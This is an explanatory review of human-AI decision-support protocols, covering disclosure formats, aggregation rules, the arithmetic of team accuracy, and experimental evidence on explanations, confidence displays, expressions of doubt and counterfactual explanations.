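# Interaction protocols for AI decision support: what the AI discloses, what the person may do, and who settles the answer

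## What a decision-support protocol consists of

AI decision support uses an AI system to help a person make a decision. A radiologist reads a scan with a program that marks likely tumours; a bank officer sees an estimated risk of default next to a loan application; a judge receives a score for the chance that a defendant will reoffend. *Addressing the Synergy Gap* (Turchi, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Joseph Licklider, who in 1960 proposed a "man-computer symbiosis" in which computers would extend human thinking and not simply automate it. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a survey of more than 100 papers, notes that safety, legal and ethical concerns have often ruled out full automation in medicine, finance and criminal justice.

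An interaction protocol is the set of rules under which a person and an AI work together. For example, a doctor may have to judge whether a shadow on a lung scan is cancer, with help from an AI that has analysed the same scan. The hospital could show the AI's answer immediately or withhold it until the doctor has recorded a first opinion. It could let the doctor overrule the AI freely or require a written reason. If the two still disagree, the doctor's answer could stand, or a third reader could decide. These rules may affect how many cancers are missed, even when the doctor and the AI stay the same.

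A protocol has three parts:

- The *disclosure* is anything the AI shows the person about a case, including the fact that it declines to answer.
- The *response* is what the person may do next.
- The *aggregation rule* turns the judgements of people and AI into one final answer. It exists even where nobody has written it down: if the doctor signs the report and nobody checks it, the rule is that the person decides.

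The options below are the common ones, with invented figures for the scan.

| Part | Option | In the scan example |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Answer | "Cancer" |
| | Probability | "82% likely to be cancer" |
| | Words of doubt | "Probably cancer, but the image is blurred" |
| | Track record | "Right on 91 of the last 100 scans like this" |
| | Explanation | A heat map of the areas that weighed most in the answer |
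| | Counterfactual explanation | "With a smooth edge, the answer would have been benign" |
| | Evidence | Similar past scans with their biopsy results, and no verdict |
| | Candidate list | "Cancer, scar or infection" |
| | Silence | No answer; the doctor reads the scan alone |
| Response | Accept | The doctor adopts the AI's answer |
| | Reject | The doctor gives a different answer |
| | Revise | The doctor moves from 30% to 60% sure of cancer |
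| | Query | The doctor asks what else the shadow could be |
| | Delegate | The doctor leaves the scan to the AI |
| | Escalate | The doctor sends the scan to a senior colleague |
| Aggregation rule | Person decides | The doctor's answer stands |
| | AI decides | The AI's answer stands |
| | Routing by confidence | The AI settles scans on which it is at least 98% sure; doctors settle the rest |
| | Vote | Two doctors and the AI each answer, and the majority wins |
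| | Weighted average | 0.7 × the AI's probability + 0.3 × the doctor's |

Some of these options have technical names. A candidate list built to contain the right answer with a chosen probability, say 95%, is called a *prediction set*. Giving no answer on a case is called *abstention* or *deferral*. Routing cases by confidence is called *selective automation*.

Probabilities and confidence routing both depend on *calibration*, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. If the AI is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. If it is overconfident, a 98% threshold lets through more errors than the hospital expected, and no doctor sees them. Lai and colleagues warn that some deep-learning models are prone to overconfidence, and found little discussion in the literature of whether displayed probabilities were reliable. Even a perfectly calibrated AI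 can be useless to the doctor, as when one scan in ten shows cancer and the AI puts every patient's risk at 10%.

Turchi and colleagues object to thinking in fixed protocols. They would treat interaction as an adaptive relationship in which the AI is sometimes a coach and sometimes a provocateur. A protocol can allow for this if it also specifies when the roles change. It specifies much less in an open-ended conversation, so a hospital that tests one such conversation learns less about how the next will go.

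### Which protocols researchers have tried

Most possible combinations have had little study. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (Gomez et al., 2025) reviewed 105 articles from 2013 to June 2023, broke their experiments down into 131 sequences of steps, and found seven recurring patterns. A sequence can contain several patterns, so the pattern counts add up to more than 131.

| Pattern | What happens | Sequences |
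|---|---|---|
| AI-first | The person sees the case and the AI's answer together | 67 |
| AI-follow | The person answers, sees the AI's answer, then answers again | 28 |
| Request-driven | The person must ask for the AI's answer or for supporting information | 25 |
| Secondary assistance | The AI supplies something related, such as a risk category, but no solution | 16 |
| User-guided adjustment | The person changes the AI's inputs or corrects its output | 9 |
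| Delegation | The person or the AI hands the decision to the other | 9 |
| AI-guided dialogue | The AI asks for information step by step, then answers | 6 |

About half of the sequences were of the simplest kind. The AI added something to its answer, such as an explanation or a confidence score, in 81% of the AI-first sequences and 68% of the AI-follow ones. Researchers varied the aggregation rule far less. The person nearly always made the final decision, and the review mentions only one study that averaged independent answers from the person and the AI.

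Both common patterns have a known weakness. Under AI-first, the person may anchor on the AI's answer before thinking the case through. AI-follow guards against that, but people may then defend their first answer. Gomez and colleagues cite a clinical imaging study in which participants rarely revised a provisional diagnosis when the AI disagreed with it. Their review is a limited guide to practice because non-experts performed most of the tasks it covers. Most of the experiments also ended at the decision, so participants did not experience the consequences. The review's search ended too early to include much work on chat assistants.

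### When a team beats its AI

A little arithmetic shows what any of these protocols has to achieve. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, the share of scans on which its answer is right. On those scans, let *g* be the share on which the doctor's final answer is also right: the *agreement rate*. On the remaining scans, a share of 1 − *a*, the AI is wrong. Let *r* be the share of these on which the final answer is nevertheless right: the *recovery rate*. Every scan belongs to one group or the other, so

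team accuracy = *a* × *g* + (1 − *a*) × *r*.

This is an accounting identity. It makes no assumption about psychology, and it holds whenever the AI has an answer for every case. (Where the AI abstains, those cases form a further group with an accuracy of their own.) The AI alone scores *a*. Subtracting that from both sides gives

team accuracy − *a* = (1 − *a*) × *r* − *a* × (1 − *g*).

The first term on the right counts the AI's errors that the doctor fixes, and the second counts the AI's correct answers that the doctor changes to wrong ones. The team beats the AI only if (1 − *a*) × *r* exceeds *a* × (1 − *g*).

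If an AI is right on 800 of 1,000 scans and a doctor has an agreement rate of 0.90, the doctor changes 80 of the AI's correct answers to wrong ones. For the team to be more accurate than the AI alone, the doctor must correct more than 80 of the AI's 200 errors, which means a recovery rate above 0.40. If the AI improves to 95% accuracy and the agreement rate stays at 0.90, the doctor changes 95 correct answers to wrong ones, but the AI makes only 50 errors. Even if the doctor corrected all 50, the team would get 905 scans right, compared with 950 for the AI alone.

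The required recovery rate rises steeply as the AI becomes more accurate. With *g* at 0.90, it must exceed 0.57 for an AI that is right 85% of the time and 0.90 for one that is right 90% of the time. Above roughly 91% accuracy, no recovery rate is high enough. To improve on an AI that is right 95% of the time while correcting 40% of its errors, the doctor would have to keep about 98% of its correct answers.

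Beating the unaided doctor is much easier. Suppose the doctor alone is right on 70% of scans, and with the 80% AI has an agreement rate of 0.90 and a recovery rate of 0.30. The team is then right on 78% of scans, eight points above the doctor alone and two below the AI alone. Researchers call the gain over the person *augmentation* and reserve *complementarity*, or synergy, for a team that beats both the person alone and the AI alone. Accuracy also gives all errors equal weight, but a hospital may reasonably accept a few more false alarms to miss fewer cancers.

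How often people follow the AI is a poor guide to how well they use it. Suppose an AI answers a yes-or-no question about 100 scans and gets 80 right, and two doctors each follow it on 80 scans. One rejects exactly the 20 wrong answers and scores 100%. The other rejects 20 answers at random, on average 16 right and 4 wrong, and so scores 68% on average. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability of following the AI, and separately measures the loss from failing to tell cases apart.

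*Over-reliance* is following wrong AI advice when the person would have done better without it. *Under-reliance* is rejecting advice that is right. To establish over-reliance, a researcher needs to know what the person would have said unaided, which is why *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) sorts cases by whether the person's own judgement, the AI's advice and the final decision were each right. If a doctor was wrong before seeing the AI's wrong answer and is still wrong afterwards, this is not over-reliance, because the doctor would not have done better without the advice.

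The two rates can also move in opposite directions and leave overall accuracy unchanged. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), when recommendations came with a predicted outcome, participants followed more of the correct ones (83.8%) but overrode fewer of the wrong ones (29.1%). Accuracy stayed between 65.5% and 66.9% in all three conditions. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) also reports accuracy separately for cases where the AI was right and where it was wrong, using 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence. Showing people the AI's two leading candidate answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance.

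Recovery also requires the person to know something that the AI does not. *From Text to Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that a person and an AI together are less likely to outperform either alone when their decisions are closely correlated or when one is much more accurate than the other. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* credits the success of pooled diagnoses to doctors and AI systems making systematically different errors.

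### What pooled experiments have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the standard evidence on complementarity. It is a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many experiments, and its plan was registered in advance. It covers experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Vaccaro and colleagues kept 74 papers from 5,126 search results, with 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. An effect size here is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of scores among participants, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

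People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74). Against the better of the two parties, they did worse:

| Group of results | Effect sizes | Team against the better of person and AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) |
| Person better alone | 121 | +0.46 (0.28 to 0.65) |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10) |
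| Creation tasks | 34 | +0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48) |
| Explanation shown | 142 | −0.25 (−0.43 to −0.06) |
| No explanation | 228 | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) |
| AI confidence shown | 101 | −0.12 (−0.31 to 0.07) |
| No AI confidence | 269 | −0.29 (−0.50 to −0.08) |

Relative skill made the largest difference. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong that used the same interface for different tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on each. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was below the AI's own score. At classifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which was above both. By the identity, the bird result implies a recovery rate of at least 0.63, even if participants never spoiled a correct answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when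 to trust the AI. A simpler possibility is that people who score 55% on a choice between real and fake are barely above guessing, and have little knowledge to help them correct the AI's mistakes.

Combining people and AI worked significantly better for creation tasks, such as writing a text, than for decision tasks, though the average gain on creation tasks could be chance. Neither explanations nor confidence displays made a significant difference, and the paper suggested that researchers give them less attention. That advice may be premature. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the same 74 papers and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. When people saw explanations without such feedback, the team did worse than the better of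 the person or the AI alone, with an estimated effect of −0.31 (interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was +0.30, but it rests on 24 effect sizes and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. No study had varied feedback experimentally, so some other feature of those studies could explain the difference. Feedback is still a plausible cause, since a doctor who never hears the biopsy result has no way to learn which explanations to distrust.

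The 2024 figures also varied greatly between experiments, and most of the AI systems were not generative. An update by the same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI and draws on almost entirely different studies. AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each step. Across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61). Only 171 effect sizes allowed a comparison with the AI alone, and in these, people with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone (−0.35, −0.52 to −0.18). The earlier pattern therefore also holds for generative AI. In the earlier data, the yearly averages rose from −0.56 in 2020 to +0.11 in 2023, but the newer estimate gives no sign that this apparent improvement continued.

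There are too few studies in medicine alone to conclude much. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found ten eligible studies, only two of which measured accuracy in diagnosis or interpretation. The pooled ratio of accuracy with AI to accuracy without it was 1.59, but the interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, so AI could have greatly reduced or greatly increased accuracy. In studies that also tested the AI alone, clinicians with AI did not always outperform it.

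In the 2026 update, experiments that included explanations showed larger gains over the person alone than experiments without them. In the 2024 data, the gains were about the same with explanations (0.62) as without them (0.65). The newer result doesn't necessarily mean that explanations help people catch the AI's mistakes. When the AI performs better than the person, an explanation that only persuades people to follow the AI more often also raises the gain, without correcting any of the AI's errors.

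In the 2026 analysis, dividing the work between people and AI was associated with better results on both comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as an idea to test in new experiments, because studies that divide the work may differ from the others in other ways. Their 2024 analysis included only three such experiments. In one, by Hemmer and colleagues, a model handled the images on which it predicted it would be more confident than a person and passed the rest to a person. The combination scored 84%, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. In another, an AI drafted summaries of posts and people edited them. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, compared with 5.8 for summaries people wrote themselves.

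## Probabilities, track records and explanations: experiments with puzzles and law-school questions

If explanations and confidence scores make no significant difference on average, they may do little anywhere, or they may help with some tasks and do harm with others. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy compared the two in 2020 and found that confidence scores helped people judge when to trust a model, according to *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025). In 2021, Bansal, Wu and colleagues found that people did better at judging the sentiment of texts and answering questions when they saw the AI's confidence as a number, according to *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024).

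In *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested probabilities and explanations on two very different tasks. They reported agreement and recovery rates separately, so the accounting identity can show where each gain or loss came from.

### One decision in three stages

Their first study separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. Twenty-seven people worked through up to 16 visual puzzles like those in intelligence tests. Each puzzle showed a three-by-three grid of shapes with one panel missing, and eight candidates for the gap. Participants chose an answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. Finally, they saw an explanation and could change their answer again. For half of the puzzles, the explanation was a short text by a language model, Claude 3.7, and for the other half it was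 a heat map of the parts of the image that had most influenced the AI's answer. The researchers told participants that the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past.

| Stage | Accuracy | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After its explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The answer raised accuracy by almost 13 points, with little change in confidence. The explanation barely changed accuracy but raised confidence, though only by a fifth of a point on a five-point scale. Both increases were statistically significant.

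Participants who were less confident in their first answer adopted the AI's answer more often. Those who rated their confidence 1 did so 81.8% of the time, and those who rated it 5 did so 35.9% of the time. The link was about equally strong with texts and with heat maps. The staged design may also have weakened the explanations' effect, because participants had already committed themselves twice by the time they saw one. In ordinary use, an explanation usually appears together with the AI's answer, as it did in the next two studies.

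### The same comparison on two tasks

In the puzzle comparison, 100 people in five groups of 20 each solved ten hard puzzles. One group had no AI. The others saw the AI's answer alone, with a written explanation, with a heat map, or with the model's percentages for all eight options. In the law-school comparison, 80 people in four groups of 20 each answered ten logical-reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Each question asks the reader to analyse a short argument and pick one of four options. Explanations written by human experts replaced the heat maps in this comparison. The researchers chose items for both tasks so that the AI was right on six out of ten.

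| Task | Support | Agreement rate | Recovery rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Answer and AI explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| | Answer and probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| | Confidence rule (calculated afterwards) | 95.0% | 31.2% | 69.5% |
| Law-school questions | Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| | Answer and AI explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| | Answer and expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
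| | Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the puzzles, people without AI were right 24.6% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. People shown only the AI's answer were right 53.5% of the time, and those also shown a heat map were right 55.0% of the time. The group that saw probabilities matched the AI's accuracy of 60%, and all the other groups scored below it.

Participants clearly outperformed the AI only on law-school questions where it explained its answers. Twenty people answered ten questions each, and the AI was right on 120 of these 200 answers. Participants kept 107 of the 120 correct answers and fixed 38 of the 80 errors. The identity therefore gives an accuracy of 0.6 × 0.892 + 0.4 × 0.475 = 0.725, which is 12.5 percentage points above the AI's. Participants were also 24 points more accurate than the group that saw only the AI's answer. Sixteen of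 those points came from keeping more correct answers and eight from fixing more errors. Nobody answered the law-school questions without AI, so the study could not fully test for complementarity. But the group that saw no explanations scored only 48.5%, so an unaided score above 72.5% is unlikely.

With the puzzles, participants who read explanations kept 101 of 120 correct answers, ten more than those who saw probabilities. But they fixed only 13 of 80 errors, compared with 30 for the probability group, so overall accuracy was 3.5 points higher with probabilities.

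That ranking depends on how accurate the AI is. Suppose the AI had been right on 90% of the puzzles and each group had kept its agreement and recovery rates. Explanations would then have led to 77.4% accuracy and probabilities to 72.0%, because the AI's errors would have been rare and keeping its correct answers would have mattered most. The order switches at an AI accuracy of about 72%. The law-school group with explanations would also have lost its advantage, scoring 85% with an AI that scored 90%. These are not forecasts, because people might follow a better AI more often. Still, they mean that a hospital with a highly accurate system can't choose its display based on an experiment with an AI that was wrong four times in ten.

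The confidence rule in the table is a simple form of selective automation. It accepted the AI's answer whenever the model's first choice was more than 10 percentage points ahead of its second, and otherwise kept the participant's. Cohen and colleagues calculated its score from the answers of the 20 people who had seen probabilities. The rule fixed 25 errors, compared with 30 fixed by those people, but it kept 114 correct answers, compared with their 91. Its whole advantage therefore came from stopping people from overruling the AI when it was right.

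### How firm the puzzle result is

The two puzzle groups differed in more than the display. Every answer in the explanation group came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while those in the probability group came from DCNet, a neural network built for such puzzles. The researchers picked ten puzzles for each group, six that its model answered correctly and four that it got wrong, so the groups did not solve the same set. Each recovery rate is based on 20 people's attempts at only four puzzles. If DCNet happened to fail on puzzles that people find easier, its group would have corrected more errors regardless of the display.

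The first version of the preprint overstated these results. Its abstract claimed that explanations "substantially suppress users' ability to recover from model errors", and it reported a highly significant difference in recovery across the puzzle conditions. That test counted the confidence rule as a sixth group, although the rule's figures came from people already in another group. The test statistic was also identical to the one for accuracy, which suggests a copying error. In the current version, the difference in recovery on the puzzles narrowly misses statistical significance (p = .055), and the authors describe the confidence rule as a theoretical benchmark. The evidence that explanations hide errors is therefore suggestive at best.

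The law-school result is firmer. Accuracy was higher with AI explanations than in each of the other three groups (p < .001). It is less certain how much of this was due to better recovery, because the current version of the paper still gives the same test statistic for recovery and accuracy.

The first version also argued that people's opinions of an AI display are a poor guide to how well it works. The staged study partly supports this, since confidence rose but accuracy did not. The ratings in the two larger studies are evidence against it. Puzzle solvers rated probabilities highest for clarity, understanding and trust, and law-school participants rated AI explanations highest on all three. In both studies, the display with the highest ratings also had the highest accuracy.

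### Why explanations might help with arguments and not with pictures

Cohen and colleagues attribute the difference to format. A puzzle solver holds shapes and positions in mind and has to translate sentences about them back into a picture. A law-school question is in words, so a written explanation can break the argument into steps without translation.

Format can't fully account for the result, because the expert explanations were also written text about written questions. Bansal and colleagues had prepared them for their 2021 study by condensing explanations from a commercial LSAT guide to at most two sentences and writing their own for the wrong options, which the guide did not explain. Participants scored 55.5% with the expert explanations, 17 points lower than with the AI's.

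A second possible answer is that an explanation helps when the reader can check it. A reader told that an argument has cause and effect reversed can check by rereading a few lines. A reader can also check a claim that each row of a puzzle rotates a shape by 90 degrees, but this takes more work, and a reader who finds the claim false still has seven other candidates to examine.

The study's design also made the AI's answers easier to check on the law-school questions. The researchers prompted the model to write a sentence or two about every answer option in those questions, but only about the chosen answer in the puzzles. Someone who doubted the AI's choice on a law-school question could therefore read the case for the other options. The law-school questions also had fewer options, so a person who correctly rejected the AI's answer and then guessed would be right one time in three, compared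 with one time in seven on a puzzle. Either difference could have raised the recovery rate on the law-school questions, even if it made no difference whether a question used pictures or words.

If explanations help mainly by letting people check answers, they should do little for readers who have nothing to check them against. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) describes one such case. Participants, most of them without specialist training, saw a language model's answers to exam questions in subjects such as physics and history, along with its explanations. They estimated the chance that each answer was right and then answered the question themselves.

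Participants' estimates were only slightly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, their estimates would be higher for the correct one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model's internal probabilities, which participants did not see, would be higher for the correct one about 75% of the time. The explanations did not convey information about reliability that was present inside the model.

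Participants' own answers were no more accurate than the model's. Participants were right 51% of the time with GPT-3.5, which was right 52% of the time, and 45% of the time with Google's PaLM 2, which was right 47% of the time. They chose the model's answer in 82% of cases. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Someone who doesn't know physics will find it hard to spot the errors in a fluent explanation of a physics problem.

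Predictions about people's lives pose a different obstacle, because checking an explanation can reveal little about whether the prediction is right. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to judge from a table of facts whether an adult earned more than a certain sum or whether a student passed a course. Explanations from GPT-4o did not improve accuracy. A reader could confirm that an explanation described the table correctly, but a student's study time and parents' education don't settle whether the student passed.

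Both results fit the idea that checking matters, but another experiment counts against a simple version of it. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) also used law-school logic questions, with a language model that was equally likely to be right or wrong. Marusich and colleagues report that, in this experiment, help from the model raised people's accuracy by 10%, but they still did 4% worse than the model alone. Being able to check an argument evidently does not guarantee that people will check it, or do it well. A direct test would keep the questions and answers fixed and vary only how hard the explanation is to verify.

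### Persuasive wording

In the first version of their preprint, Cohen and colleagues blamed fluency, which raises the question of whether more persuasive explanations mislead people more. Marusich and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-4o the same cases with different instructions. One group of participants saw only the prediction. The other groups also read a neutral, a persuasive or an extremely persuasive explanation, the last of which contained exaggerated and manipulative language. Each participant made 20 decisions with a model whose predictions were correct in roughly 67% to 76% of cases, and found out after each decision whether it was right.

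The researchers had predicted that more persuasive explanations would make people follow the AI more often and decide less accurately, but neither pattern appeared. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups (p = .44). People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with none (p = .03), but this effect seemed to fade as the wording became more extreme, perhaps because readers found the strongest versions unconvincing.

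In an exploratory analysis, people given explanations followed both right and wrong predictions more often, and in some groups the increase was at least as large for the wrong ones. This is why accuracy stayed flat despite the extra reliance. The share of participants who beat the AI was 30.0% with the prediction alone and 31.2% with neutral explanations. With the two persuasive styles it was 22.5% and 23.8%, though this gap could be chance. Extremely persuasive explanations also slowed people down, even though timing began only once the full text was on the screen.

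These explanations supported whatever answer GPT-4o had actually predicted, so the results do not apply to a system that argues for an answer in order to deceive. The experiment also tested only a single message, so the AI could not respond to objections.

### Track records: overall and on similar cases

A person who can't check an answer directly may still be able to use information about how often the AI is right. The simplest kind is a single figure for overall accuracy, which can't help anyone decide which answers to reject because it is the same for every case. A track record on similar cases can help with that decision.

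Behzad and colleagues compared these options with 272 people, who judged from details such as age, education and working hours whether a Californian earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI was right in 80% of cases. After ten practice cases, each person made 40 decisions and learned the right answer after every one.

| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% |
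| The answer, and the AI's overall accuracy of 80% | 79.6% |
| The answer, and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| The answer, overall accuracy, and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

To produce the figures for similar people, the researchers trained a second, simpler model, a decision tree, to predict when the first would be wrong. A decision tree sorts cases into groups through a series of questions about their features. For each new person, the screen showed how often the AI had been right about others in the same group, for example 82.5% of the time.

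Only the last two groups in the table did significantly better than people without AI. Both also scored slightly above the AI's 80%, which is rare in this field, but Behzad and colleagues tested their scores against the unaided group's, not the AI's. They collected the unaided group's data separately, so chance differences in who took part could explain some of the gap between that group and the other two. The feedback after each decision may also have helped, as Berger and colleagues suspected it does with explanations.

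In the same study, telling people the AI's overall accuracy raised the odds that they followed it by about a third, whether the AI was right or wrong, though only the increase for correct answers was statistically significant. Confidence scores and similar-case figures each roughly doubled the odds of following a correct answer, compared with seeing the answer alone.

When the AI was wrong, these two displays appeared to make no difference on average, because two opposite effects offset each other. The researchers had chosen the AI's eight errors so that the displayed figure was appropriately low for four and misleadingly high for the other four. When it was low, the odds that people followed the error fell by about 40% with confidence scores and 45% with similar-case figures. When it was high, the odds rose to 2.8 times and 1.9 times their level without a display. People used the figures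 sensibly, so the effect of such a display elsewhere will depend on how many of the AI's errors come with high confidence.

In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) use the same experiment to recommend that clinical systems show performance on similar past cases, and they describe this information as especially valuable when the AI is wrong but confident. The original figures only weakly support that claim. People who saw similar-case information were more likely to follow confident errors than people who saw no information. The increase was smaller than with confidence scores, but the difference was not significant, and the group with confidence scores had the slightly higher average. The participants were also members of the public estimating incomes, so whether doctors would use either display in the same way has not been tested.

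### Words of doubt

When chatbots indicate how reliable an answer is, they usually do so in words. In 2023, Kim and colleagues tested the effect of such wording on 404 people, who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could search the internet. Most of them also saw answers attributed to a fictional AI search engine. The researchers took these answers from Microsoft's Copilot and selected them so that half were wrong. For some participants, half of the answers opened with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Others saw an impersonal version, such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

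| Group | Agreed with the AI | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI without words of doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person doubt significantly lowered agreement with the AI and significantly raised accuracy. The impersonal phrases had effects in the same direction, but those could be chance. The researchers added doubt at random, so an uncertain phrase was no more likely to accompany a wrong answer than a right one. Because the AI was right half of the time, rejecting more of its answers at random would have lost participants as many points as it gained them. They must therefore have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

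They probably did so by looking things up. In the group with first-person doubt, people reported basing their answer on their own internet search 34.1% of the time when the AI expressed doubt and 23.0% of the time when it did not. The figure was 92.9% for people without AI, who were the most accurate group. The expressions of doubt mostly recovered accuracy that people had lost by reading an unreliable AI's answers instead of searching. If the AI were usually right, there would be less accuracy to recover, and checking would more often waste time. People who saw first-person doubt were also less willing to use the system again, which is a drawback for the provider.

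Steyvers and colleagues tried to make words of doubt informative by having language models write explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". They also varied the length of the explanations. People adjusted their estimates in line with the wording. They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, though the longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong. For one of the models, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a short one 34.

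The researchers then looked only at cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal probability, so that "I am not sure" appeared when that probability was low. In these cases people judged the model's reliability considerably better, but their own answers were no more accurate. They could tell which answers to distrust but didn't know the correct ones. The people in the medical study could search for a better answer, whereas these participants had only the model's response and their own knowledge. Expressing doubt can raise the recovery rate only if the person has another way to find the right answer.

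They also have to appear in the right places, and chatbots have been poor at this by default. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, concluded that language models systematically fail to convey how uncertain they are, which leads people to rely on wrong answers. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that newer models' stated confidence still exceeds their accuracy on average. The models are more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, gave more finely graded estimates.

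This may explain why probabilities helped so little on the law-school questions. On the puzzles, the percentages came directly from DCNet and followed its accuracy fairly well. For the law-school questions, Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 to state its confidence in each option, and it often gave its chosen answer a very high figure whether or not that answer was right. Participants who saw these figures scored 47.0%, about the same as those who saw none. Because the quality of the probabilities also differed between the two tasks, the results do not show that probabilities suit pictures better than words.

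Designers can also mark uncertainty in parts of an answer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment that compared marking uncertainty on individual words or word fragments, on the relations stated in an answer, and on the answer as a whole. Marking individual words made people agree with the AI more often but did not make them better at detecting errors. When relations were marked, people clicked fewer links, ran fewer web searches, and reported relying more on the AI, including its uncertainty information. In the medical study, a vague "I'm not sure" had led people to check for themselves, whereas these more detailed markings apparently gave some people the impression that the checking had already been done.

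## Showing what would change the answer: counterfactual and contrastive explanations

Ordinary explanations give reasons for the AI's answer, but some researchers have tried explanations that direct attention to the answers the AI did not give. A *counterfactual explanation* states the smallest change to a case that would flip the model's answer. For instance, a bank customer might learn that the system would have granted a loan $2,000 smaller. *Imaginative Thought*, the source of this example, reports that several hundred algorithms now generate such explanations.

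### Finding the smallest change

Let *x* be the original case, *x′* an altered version of it, *f* the model, and *d* a measure of the distance between two cases. The program looks for the *x′* that will

minimise *d*(*x*, *x′*) subject to *f*(*x′*) ≠ *f*(*x*).

If there are more than two possible answers, the designer can require a particular one.

An invented bank model uses only income and debt, both in thousands of dollars, and approves a loan when income − 2 × debt is at least 30. An applicant who earns 40 and owes 10 scores 20, so the model refuses. The model would approve the loan if the applicant earned 10 more or owed 5 less. If the explanation gives the smallest total change in dollars, it reads: "With $5,000 less debt, the answer would have been yes."

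But a dollar of debt may not be comparable to a dollar of income, so the designer could divide each change by the typical spread of that feature among applicants. With spreads of $20,000 for income and $5,000 for debt, the income route has a length of 0.5 and the debt route a length of 1.0. The applicant would then see advice to earn more, even though neither the model nor the applicant's finances have changed. With spreads of $20,000 and $10,000, both routes have a length of 0.5, and so does every mixture of them, such as earning $5,000 more and owing $2,500 less. An applicant who sees one of these routes may think it is the only one.

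Models with many features rarely allow an exact solution, so programs search by trial and error. A genetic algorithm, for example, generates many altered cases, keeps those that flip the answer with little change, and combines them to produce better ones.

### When a counterfactual misleads

The formula does not rule out impossible changes, so the nearest case with a different answer might be an applicant ten years younger. Designers can forbid changes to some features and limit others to a realistic range. In medicine, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) warns that a counterfactual may be useless if the diagnosis changes only after an implausible or excessive modification. Even among possible changes, the nearest is often not the one people want. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found in a pilot with 20 online workers that the nearest counterfactual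 matched their preference only 63.81% of the time.

A more serious mistake is to assume that whatever changes the model's answer would also change the outcome in the world. Suppose the bank's model has learned that people with a landline repay more often, because homeowners are more likely to have one. Installing a landline could change the model's answer without making the applicant better able to repay. In the user study *EUCA* (2021), participants tended to assume that explanations were causal when the predictions concerned their own house or health. One participant presumed that the national health authority backed the suggested changes.

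A causal counterfactual requires a model of how the features affect one another. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes calculating one by changing one feature, updating everything it affects while holding chance influences fixed, and recomputing the outcome. If the applicant pays off $5,000 of debt from savings, the savings fall too, and a bank that counts savings might still refuse.

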